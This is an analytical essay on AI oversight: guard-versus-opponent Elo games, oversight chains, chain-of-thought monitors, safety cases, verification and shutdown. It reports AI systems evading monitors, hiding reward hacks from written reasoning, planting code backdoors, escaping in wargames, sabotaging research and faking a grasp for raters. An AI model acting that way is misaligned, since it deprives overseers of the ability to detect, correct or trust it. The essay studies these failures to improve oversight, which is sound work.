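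They treat oversight as a game between a *guard*, usually the weaker model, and an *opponent* that tries to evade it.

### Elo ratings for guards and opponents

The measurements use Elo ratings, as in chess. If the guard's rating is $E_G$ and the opponent's is $E_H$, the guard wins with probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}.$$

A guard with the same rating as its opponent wins half the time, and one 400 points behind wins 9.1% of the time.

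Each model has separate ratings as a guard and as an opponent, because it may be better at one role. It also has a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots answered better. Engels and colleagues plotted the game ratings against the general ones. They expected a line that is flat for models too weak to play, then rises, then flattens again when extra ability no longer helps.

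This pattern appeared in a simple game where players take turns counting up by one to four numbers, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by stopping at 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. Once models discovered this strategy, further ability made no difference.

The *slope* of the rising part is the number of points a model gains at the game for each point it gains in general rating. Suppose the slope is 0.5 for guards and 2 for opponents. If both sides gain 100 points of general rating, the guard gains 50 points at the game and the opponent gains 200, so the guard falls another 150 points behind.

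### Four games

In *debate*, the guard is the judge and the opponent argues both sides. In *Mafia*, the guards are five villagers who try to identify a sixth player who secretly eliminates them one by one. In *backdoor code*, the opponent alters a program so that it passes its tests but fails on one chosen input, and the guard looks for the change. In *wargames*, the opponent plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, the guard plays its monitor, and a third model narrates what happens.

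The last column of the table gives the estimated success rate when the final opponent's general rating is 400 points above the first guard's and the company uses the best number of intermediate overseers.

| Game | Guards with more general ability | Opponents with more general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | better | about the same | 51.7% |
| Mafia | much better | better | 13.5% |
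| Backdoor code | slightly better | much better | 10.0% |
| Wargames | better | about the same | 9.4% |

The much higher figure for debate is not directly comparable with the others, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, whereas a guard that played at random in the other games would almost never win.

The slopes differ for reasons specific to each game. In debate, a more persuasive model argues better for both answers, so its gains largely cancel out, while improving the judge still helps. In wargames, weak and strong opponents used similar strategies, which may be why the strong ones didn't escape more often.

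In backdoor code, stronger opponents won more often because more of their back doors worked. Their working back doors were no more likely to fool the guard than those of weaker opponents. The steep slope thus reflects programming skill more than deception, and it should level off once nearly every back door works. The 10.0% estimate was calculated as if the slope never levels off, so it may be too pessimistic. Even the strongest opponents in the experiment did not win significantly more than half their games against the weakest guards.

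The estimate could also be too optimistic because many of these back doors were obvious to people, and real ones can be spread across several files. The game as described has no penalty for rejecting harmless programs, so a guard that rejected everything would always win.

### Chains of overseers

Suppose a company trusts its current model and wants to use one that is 400 points stronger. The trusted model could oversee the stronger one directly, or it could oversee a model 200 points stronger, which would then oversee the final one. Engels and colleagues call this chained approach *nested scalable oversight*. Every step has to succeed, so they multiply the steps' success rates to get the success rate of the whole chain.

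Let *G* be the gap in general rating, and *D* the number of points by which the final opponent is ahead of the first guard at the game. If both slopes are 1 and the chain has *n* equal steps, it succeeds with probability

$$p(n)=\left(1+10^{(D-G+G/n)/400}\right)^{-n}.$$

For *G* = 400, this gives:

| Steps | Final opponent 400 points ahead at the game | Final opponent level with the first guard at the game |
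|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 55.7% |

In the middle column, a guard and an opponent of equal general ability are equally good at the game. Halving the gap raises each step's success rate from 9.1% to 24%, but both steps succeed only 5.8% of the time. In the right-hand column, a guard is 400 points better at the game than an opponent of equal general ability. In the two-step chain, each guard is then 200 points better than its opponent, so each step succeeds 76% of the time and the whole chain 57.7%.

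Splitting the gap therefore helps only where the task favours the guard by a large enough margin. With a general gap of 400 points and slopes of 1, two steps beat one only if a guard is at least 174 points better at the game than an opponent of equal general ability. If the general gap is less than about 240 points, two steps never beat one.

At a general gap of 400 points, a chain can reduce the failure rate by only about 37%, even if the task overwhelmingly favours the guard. A chain can reduce failures much more over larger gaps. At 1,500 points, under the same condition, the best chain has nine steps and fails about 240 times less often than a single step.

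A chain cannot help if opponents don't get better at the game as their general ability rises. The first guard then faces an opponent of the same skill however small the step is, and each further step adds another chance of failure. Chains can therefore help little in debate and wargames, where opponents' ratings barely rise with general ability.

A company would probably repeat the process for each new generation of models. If each chain succeeded 95% of the time, the chance that every chain had succeeded would fall below half by the 14th generation.

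### Older models and role-play

The success rates at a gap of 400 points are extrapolations from the fitted lines, because the models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, from 1103 for Llama 3.2 3B to 1377 for a version of ChatGPT-4o. Engels and colleagues ran most of the experiments between February and April 2025, and current models are far more capable.

The opponents also deceived because they were instructed to. In wargames, Gemini 2.0 Flash was the narrator and decided whether the AI had escaped. In 12% of the transcripts, the scientist whom the AI tries to manipulate was Dr. Anya Sharma, a character who seems to come from a chatbot website. The results may therefore reflect the stories this narrator tends to write as much as whether a real AI could escape.

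Newer results for Mafia and its relative Werewolf don't settle whether guards or opponents improve faster. Google DeepMind's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash lead its Werewolf ranking, but that ranking combines both roles. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* rates seven models separately as wolves and villagers, but each pair played only ten matches, so a pair's win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 16 percentage points.

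*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, 2026) found that a detector based on GPT-4-Turbo was worse at identifying the mafia members in 35 games of Mafia played by GPT-4o than in games played by humans. An overseer may therefore do worse against AI deceivers than its record against human ones suggests.

### General ability as a predictor

A single general rating can hide large differences between skills. *SocialGym* (2026) rated ten models on 18 competitive games. In the games defined by a table of payoffs, like the prisoner's dilemma, Gemma3-4B came second and the larger Gemma3-12B came last, 166 points below Gemma3-4B. By the Elo formula, the smaller model should score 72% against the larger one.

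*The Oversight Gap* (2026) found no detectable link between the general capability of nine models and their skill as monitors, but a sample that small could reveal only a strong link. On one task, the models averaged 60.9%, while a 20-line program achieved the best possible score. Once the researchers told the models what to compare, they scored nearly 100%. That improvement equals more than 900 Elo points, over three times the Elo range of the models that Engels and colleagues tested. Giving a monitor better instructions may therefore help more than using a more capable model, at least when somebody knows what to look for.

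Results from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also suggest that the size of the gap is a poor guide. The table shows how many problems each model solved alone, and how much debate improved the judge's score compared with when the judge heard only from the model that wrote the answer. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater alone | Judge alone | Change in judge's score (points) |
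|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

Gemini 3 Flash benefited from debate despite being 50 percentage points behind its debater, while gpt-oss-20B was less than 9 points behind and did not benefit measurably. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal later concluded, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, that the judge has to be above a capability threshold for debate to help. That resembles the flat first part of the curve that Engels and colleagues expected. But the threshold can't simply be the share of problems the judge can solve, since Qwen3-4B solved far more of its problems than Gemini 3 Flash did.

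People would probably be the first overseers in a real chain. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about unfamiliar science and technology, and the accuracy of individual human judges rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. If the first step of a chain succeeded 57.6% of the time, the whole chain could succeed at most 57.6% of the time, however good the later overseers were.

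### Overseers that make the same mistakes

Multiplying the success rates of the steps assumes the steps are independent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the true rate can be well above or below the product if they are dependent. For two steps that each succeed 76% of the time, the chance that both succeed could be anywhere from 52% to 76%.

There is good evidence that overseers' errors are correlated. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026), five monitors read a model's written reasoning and judged whether a hint had influenced its answer. In one setting, each monitor caught between 14% and 20% of the cases where the hint had an unstated influence. If their misses had been independent, the five together would have caught more than half of these cases. But combining the monitors did not recover the missed cases, even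 though they used models from different providers.

Shared mistakes make a second guard checking the same model less useful, but they help a chain. A chain succeeds only if every guard does, so if the guards all fail in the same situations, the chain's success rate is higher than the product of the guards' individual success rates.

### From catching a model to trusting it

The chain calculation also assumes that a model is trustworthy once its guard has won. In the backdoor code game, for example, the guard usually wins by catching the model planting a back door. The company would be unwise to make that model the next guard without correcting it first, and the calculation leaves out the chance that the correction fails.

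A problem can be hard to correct even after someone has found it. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) planted back doors in five models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Training removed them within 128 to 256 examples when the trainer knew the trigger, but in four of the five models the back door survived safety training that did not use the trigger. An overseer that notices suspicious behaviour without finding its trigger may therefore not give developers enough information to repair the model. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that ineffective corrections can let failures persist in later systems.

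A chain can lose its advantage if each step also needs a correction, even a fairly reliable one. In the favourable example above, splitting the gap in two raised the success rate from 50% to 57.7%. With corrections that work 80% of the time, the rates fall to 40% for one step and 37% for two. Two steps are better only if corrections work at least 87% of the time.

An overseer may also fail to act on a correct warning. Coffey, Odoi and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out Loud*, had AI agents negotiate over a used car priced at $12,600. The seller knew that the transmission was failing and would cost about $6,000 to replace, but had instructions to hide this. A small model read the seller's private reasoning and warned the buyer when it found deception. Buyers walked away more often after a warning, but weaker buyers often failed to make a sensible counter-offer and still accepted bad deals.

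## Which oversight schemes depend on prediction

A company rarely relies on a single kind of oversight. It might have a person approve the coding agent's riskiest commands, a smaller model watch the rest, and an engineer make backups in case both miss something. All three arrangements need a forecast. The person has to foresee what a command will do, and the company has to estimate how much the smaller model will miss. The engineer only has to know how much work would be lost between one backup and the next. Four questions bring out such differences:

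1. What does the overseer have to know before the agent acts?
2. Is it a particular action, a property of the agent's behaviour, or a rate?
3. Can the agent respond to the overseer's method, for example by learning what the overseer looks for?
4. If the forecast is only as good as the evidence allows, does the scheme still protect anyone?

### Approving commands one at a time

A reviewer who approves each command before it runs on a live server can already see the command, and so only has to predict its effects. For example, deleting last year's log files is harmless unless the billing program still reads them. Approval therefore requires a property prediction for every command, and this prediction depends as much on the server as on the agent.

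William Saunders and colleagues tried a version of this in *Trial without Error* (2017). For about four hours, a person watched a program learn to play Atari games and blocked disastrous moves. A second model then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over the blocking. This prevented all the disasters that were simple to recognise, but only some of the more complex ones. The game-playing program found situations in which the blocking model made mistakes, though it was only learning to score points and wasn't trying to deceive anyone. Some of the moves that scored points were ones the blocking model wrongly allowed.

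The scheme assumes that a dangerous action looks dangerous by itself, shortly before the harm. But a skilled agent can spread the harm over many commands that each look ordinary. Anthropic has already found transcripts in which models covertly sabotaged an AI lab's research when they objected to the experiment.

The best argument for requiring approval is that the reviewer can reject any command whose effects are unclear. The company loses some useful work this way, but the rejected commands do no harm. This protection fails when the reviewer wrongly believes they understand a command's effects, which is more likely when the agent knows the server better than the reviewer does.

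### Monitoring actions and written reasoning

An agent may issue 2,000 commands a day. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need more than five and a half hours to read them, so companies give much of this work to a weaker model that acts as a monitor. The monitor can read the agent's actions and often its *chain of thought*, the reasoning the agent writes out before it acts, so it doesn't need to predict either one. But a company that relies on the monitor when it lets the agent run is making a statistical forecast of how much of the agent's misconduct the monitor will detect.

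In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al.), a report on what such forecasts rest on. It draws on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, governments, universities and nonprofits, and concludes that current oversight depends on properties that AI systems happen to have and may well lose. The institute's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, gives three examples: models reason in text, have only a limited ability to game evaluations, and represent information internally in ways that people can interpret. The summary also states that existing techniques largely work well on today's systems. In a personal introduction to the report, Taylor (2026) suggests that oversight may be easier now than it will be later.

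The report treats monitoring only an agent's actions as the minimum level of oversight. This works when an action is clearly malicious, such as emailing the customer database to a stranger. It works much less well when the agent writes a login page with a subtle weakness, because an honest programmer could have made the same mistake. The agent's written reasoning is more informative because it may show whether the weakness was deliberate.

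Overseers who read a model's reasoning assume that an agent planning misconduct will write the plan down. Google accidentally discovered how training can weaken this assumption. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for *reward hacks*, ways to get a high score without doing the task properly, also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and was not part of any production model.

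| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | 61% less frequent |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | 26% more frequent |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

In a comparable run where the grader could not see the model's reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the change in the other run.

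Someone who looked only at the model's words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had probably risen by about a quarter. An overseer who corrected for unmentioned hacks could also be wrong. Suppose a monitor catches every hack that the model mentions and no others. At the start of training it catches 888 hacks in 1,000, so its operators learn to divide its count by 0.888 to estimate the total. By the end it catches only 636 in 1,000, and the same correction gives an estimate of 716, which is more than a quarter too low.

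Google's policy is to leave the reasoning alone, and Dragan and Popa cite the accident as a reason for it. The policy removes one cause of silent hacking, but there are others. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes models trained with a common penalty for drifting too far from their original behaviour. They learned to hack while writing reasoning about honestly solving the problem, though the penalty wasn't designed to cause this.

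Overseers also may not know how easily a model can control what it writes. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its chain of thought better than any other current model, but nobody knew this when Google released it because the test for that ability didn't exist yet. Taylor and colleagues warn that developers don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight relies on, so some could disappear unnoticed. The experts they interviewed disagree about whether future models will stop reasoning in text and reason entirely in their internal activity. If they did, a monitor would have only their actions to check.

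### Tests and the safety cases built on them

A company can also test the agent before release and use the results in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the safety case, the company might predict, for example, that the agent will not cause a catastrophe, or that it will cause less than one serious accident in 10,000 years of operation.

Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) is a real argument of this kind. Two of its claims are that the model is weak at deception on complex tasks and that it lacks consistent dangerous goals. The first helps to support the second, because an audit that finds no dangerous goals is more convincing if the model is bad at hiding them. But a model would look worse at deception than it is if it held back in the tests, or if its testers didn't know how to bring out its best performance. Anthropic acknowledges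 the second problem: "We lack high confidence in our elicitation of these capabilities." The report also considers, under each claim, whether deception could have distorted the evidence.

The unstated premise is that the model is not good at evading the tests that measure deception. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise tests, makes this less safe to assume with each generation. Defenders of safety cases can answer that the argument doesn't depend on one test, since Anthropic also cites its monitoring, trials on models that researchers deliberately made misbehave, and observations after release. But these methods add little if a single skill, such as recognising tests, defeats them all.

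Real use can differ from tests even when the system doesn't recognise that it is being tested. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing its test driver. The paper concludes that the car probably fails less than once in a million miles on similar roads. (By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound is three failures per million miles.) But once people get used to such cars, they may drive more aggressively around them, and the estimate would no longer hold. The paper also points out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, and users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

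A safety case would be out of date even sooner if the agent kept learning after release. Taylor and colleagues note that future systems may keep updating their parameters between sessions, so the system in use would no longer be the one the company tested. Retesting after every update helps, but it cannot give a complete guarantee. Gumbau Mezquita proves that for any bounded method of checking that never rejects correct evidence, some sequence of changes will pass every check while the system keeps violating the safety property. The theorem doesn't show that ordinary learning would follow such a sequence. A developer can avoid the problem by freezing the parameters, but then the agent won't learn from its work.

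### Asking the agent

Asking an agent what it would do in a situation takes far less work than testing it realistically. A company can ask about a thousand situations in an afternoon, but the overseer then relies on the agent's predictions of its own behavior.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young identify two premises behind using a language model's answers to questions to predict how an agent built from it will behave. The first, *scaffold-generalization*, is that the model's answers carry over to the agent. The agent has a *scaffold*, software that gives the model tools and memory and feeds it a long stream of information. The second, *situation-generalization*, is that behaviour in some situations carries over to the rest. They compare the questions to personality questionnaires. Psychologists can trust a questionnaire about extraversion only if people who score highly on it also behave like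 extraverts, and nobody has shown the equivalent for AI agents across the situations that matter.

In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, self-predictions made from a description alone were almost useless. The agent can also respond to self-prediction more easily than to any other method, because it writes the answers.

A better way to use an agent's reports is to ask what it did after it has acted. Taylor and colleagues describe early attempts to train models to confess to misconduct. A confession describes past actions rather than predicting future ones, and the company can sometimes check it against logs. The method still depends on whether honesty learned in training carries over to real use, which the experts dispute. It also can't reveal what the model doesn't know about itself, which Taylor notes usually makes isolated back doors much harder to catch.

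### Proofs about a model of the world

Dalrymple and colleagues think that testing alone will never justify enough confidence in dangerous systems. Their alternative, *guaranteed safe AI*, has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

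For the route planner, the world model would include the road map, bridge heights and the time each delivery takes. The specification might require that no van is sent under a bridge too low for it and that no driver works more than 11 hours. The verifier would check each day's plan against both rules before the vans leave.

Under this scheme, the overseer has to predict the world, but nobody has to predict or understand the agent. Dalrymple and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds however developers produced the AI system and even if its workings remain opaque. The agent also can't argue with the verifier. By their definition, the world model must cover every future effect relevant to the specification and err on the side of caution where possible.

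The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* objects that this only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches reality closely enough. If the map gives a bridge a clearance of 4.2 metres, but new asphalt has reduced it to 4.0, the van gets stuck even though the proof is valid.

One reply from Dalrymple and colleagues is to include the uncertainty in the guarantee. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each of *n* steps, a specification proved within the model holds in reality with a probability of at least

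$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

Forty vans that each make 25 stops make 1,000 stops a day. With a 0.1% chance of error per stop, the guarantee for a whole day is only 37%. To promise 99%, the company must know its roads well enough to cut the chance of error per stop to about 0.001%. These guarantees are lower limits, and the true probability could be much higher, since most errors in a map don't trap anyone.

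People are harder to model than bridges, so the proposal replaces predictions of individual behavior with a range of possibilities. The world model can list everything a driver might do, such as taking a break of any length from 30 to 90 minutes, and the verifier must then prove that the plan is safe in every case. This works like the quantifiers in Vingean reflection, where a proof covers all of a successor's actions without naming any. Fewer plans will pass as the list grows.

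Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be a serious danger, accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a successful agent shows only that the agent has a good enough model, and the overseer needs one that people can check. They accept that it may be impossible for a model of human behaviour to be both highly accurate and easy to interpret.

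Their last reply is stronger. Every safety scheme depends on assumptions about the world, and in a world model they are at least written down. An engineer can measure a bridge and correct the map, but would find it much harder to work out which assumptions about roads are implicit in 10,000 test results.

Researchers still disagree about how much of the world can be modelled this way. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* recommends extreme scepticism about strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near future. In a comment on that article, a defender replies that the halting problem is no obstacle because engineers can design systems to be verifiable. The defender also argues that physicists already have a complete formal account of the laws behind everyday life. But Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough to determine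 whether a molecule is poisonous, since that also depends on facts about human cells.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded an attempt to put the idea into practice. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, the original plan in early 2024 was to demonstrate useful AI under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifiable "gatekeeper". ARIA (2025) then dropped plans to develop specialised AI, because general models had improved faster than expected, and put more effort into the mathematical tools. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page reports a later move from physical applications towards cybersecurity, where much of the world model describes other software, which is easier to specify exactly than roads and drivers. There is not yet a large demonstration that the approach works in the physical world,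 though these changes don't show that it fails there.

### Ratings, debates and weak labels

Human feedback seems to avoid prediction altogether. The reviewer rates the finished program, and the developers train the agent to earn higher ratings. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues point out that people can often recognise good behaviour they could not demonstrate. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons between pairs of short clips, without anyone writing down what makes a good backflip.

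Human feedback rests on the premise that work is good if it looks good to the rater. OpenAI's announcement of the same research describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. Training rewarded the appearance of a grasp because that was all the raters could see. This makes human feedback unusually vulnerable on the third question. Even an agent with no wish to deceive anyone will adapt to the rater's mistakes, because it is trained to produce what the rater approves.

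The researchers fixed the problem by adding lines to the picture that made depth easier to judge. The best general reply is also to give raters better tools, or to let them wait until the consequences are known. A company could rate a route planner after it has run for a whole winter. But the researchers could add the lines only after somebody had noticed the robot's trick, and a rater who judges the planner before winter has to predict how it will handle snow. Developers also have to predict that good behaviour on rated work will extend to work that nobody rates.

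Debate is supposed to help with the first of these forecasts by giving the rater an opponent's criticism. Irving and colleagues base it on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The company needs to know how often its judge will pick the right side, though it doesn't need to foresee either side's arguments. That rate varied widely in the experiments with weaker judges, and there may be too few known answers to measure it for questions such as which research to fund. The debaters also respond to the judge, since each is trying to win.

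Weak supervision depends most on the second forecast. The supervisor labels existing work and doesn't have to predict anything, but the company must predict that the student already knows enough to be right about cases the supervisor cannot judge. The evidence for this comes from tasks with known answers. Burns and colleagues reply that researchers can study the problem with today's models, before anyone has to rely on a solution. This is true and makes weak supervision a promising research method, but it doesn't guarantee that the method will work.

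### Stopping the agent and undoing harm

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that if people cannot effectively interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be quite sure that its purpose is the one they really want. People who can shut the machine down and repair the damage don't need to be as sure beforehand.

They still need to know how much harm the agent can do before they stop it. That forecast is easier than the others because it can rest on the agent's permissions rather than its intentions. If the agent can send at most 20 emails an hour and somebody checks every hour, it can send at most 20 bad emails before anyone notices. If the company backs up its database every night, it can lose at most a day's data to a deletion. A more skilled agent can write more harmful emails, but it can't send more of them as long as the limit holds.

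Recovery has to be possible, though. A company can restore deleted records, but it cannot recall a customer list that a competitor has already copied. The harm also has to be visible. An hourly check does not help against a back door that stays inactive for a year, and by then every backup may contain it.

The agent can respond by preventing the shutdown or reaching the backups. Researchers use *corrigibility* for how far a system tolerates or assists correction, including being switched off. A scheme that relies on the agent's corrigibility must still predict its behaviour, and in the situation where it has most to lose. The strongest reply is to rely on equipment instead. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that it would be relatively easy to prove formally that hardware stops after a set time or obeys a remote-controlled switch. The proof would be about a chip and a clock, which are much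 simpler than the agent.

Developers can intervene before harm is complete. UK AISI describes *control protocols*, which block or roll back a suspicious output or have the model produce a new one. The experts in its study disagree about whether monitoring actions and using such protocols will be enough. If not, developers will need stronger evidence before release that the agent itself is trustworthy, which again requires predicting how it will behave.

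### Approval before release and reports after an incident

Lawmakers face the same choice. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes the MONITOR Act, a bill from Senator Adam Schiff that would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. An official who approves a model has to use evidence gathered before its release to forecast how it will behave when millions of people use it. The law could instead let the official refuse any model whose developer can't show that it is safe. As with the reviewer who rejects unclear commands, a bad forecast would then mostly keep useful products off the market, provided that the official can tell weak evidence from strong.

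California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). This duty doesn't depend on prediction, because developers only have to notice an incident and recognise what it was. It can't prevent the first incident, and undetected incidents go unreported. But the reports give regulators a record of failures in real use, which pre-release tests can't provide, and an official who later has to approve a similar model would have better evidence for predicting how it will behave.

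The law also requires developers to publish safety frameworks. These are closer to approval, because a company that explains how it will manage a risk has to indicate how large it expects the risk to be.

### The schemes compared

| Scheme | Forecast required | What the evidence says of that forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each command | What the command will do | Reliable for simple dangers. Harm spread over many ordinary commands can get through. Rejecting unclear commands preserves most of the protection. |
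| A weaker monitor | How much misconduct will be visible in actions or reasoning | Useful today, but the rate can change. In Google's run, unmentioned hacks rose from 11.2% to 36.4% of the total. |
| Tests and safety cases | How often, or whether, the agent will do harm after release | Good for frequent failures under similar conditions. Weak for rare harms and for agents that recognise tests. |
| Asking the agent | The agent's own account of what it would do | Nearly useless for patterns of conduct when the agent has only a description to go on. |
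| World model and verifier | How the world will respond to the agent's outputs | Strong where people can write down the relevant facts. Unproven for open-ended goals and for society at large. |
| Human feedback | Whether work that looks good is good, and whether unrated work will be too | Works when raters can recognise success. Training exploits the mistakes they don't notice. |
| Debate | How often this judge will pick the right side | Varies with the judge, the debaters and the task. Measurable only where somebody knows the answers. |
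| Weak supervision | Whether the student will be right where the supervisor can't judge | Encouraging on many tasks with known answers, weaker on human preferences. Untestable without some correct labels. |
| Shutdown and reversal | The most harm possible before somebody intervenes | Easy to calculate from firm limits on what the agent can do. No help with hidden or irreversible harm. |
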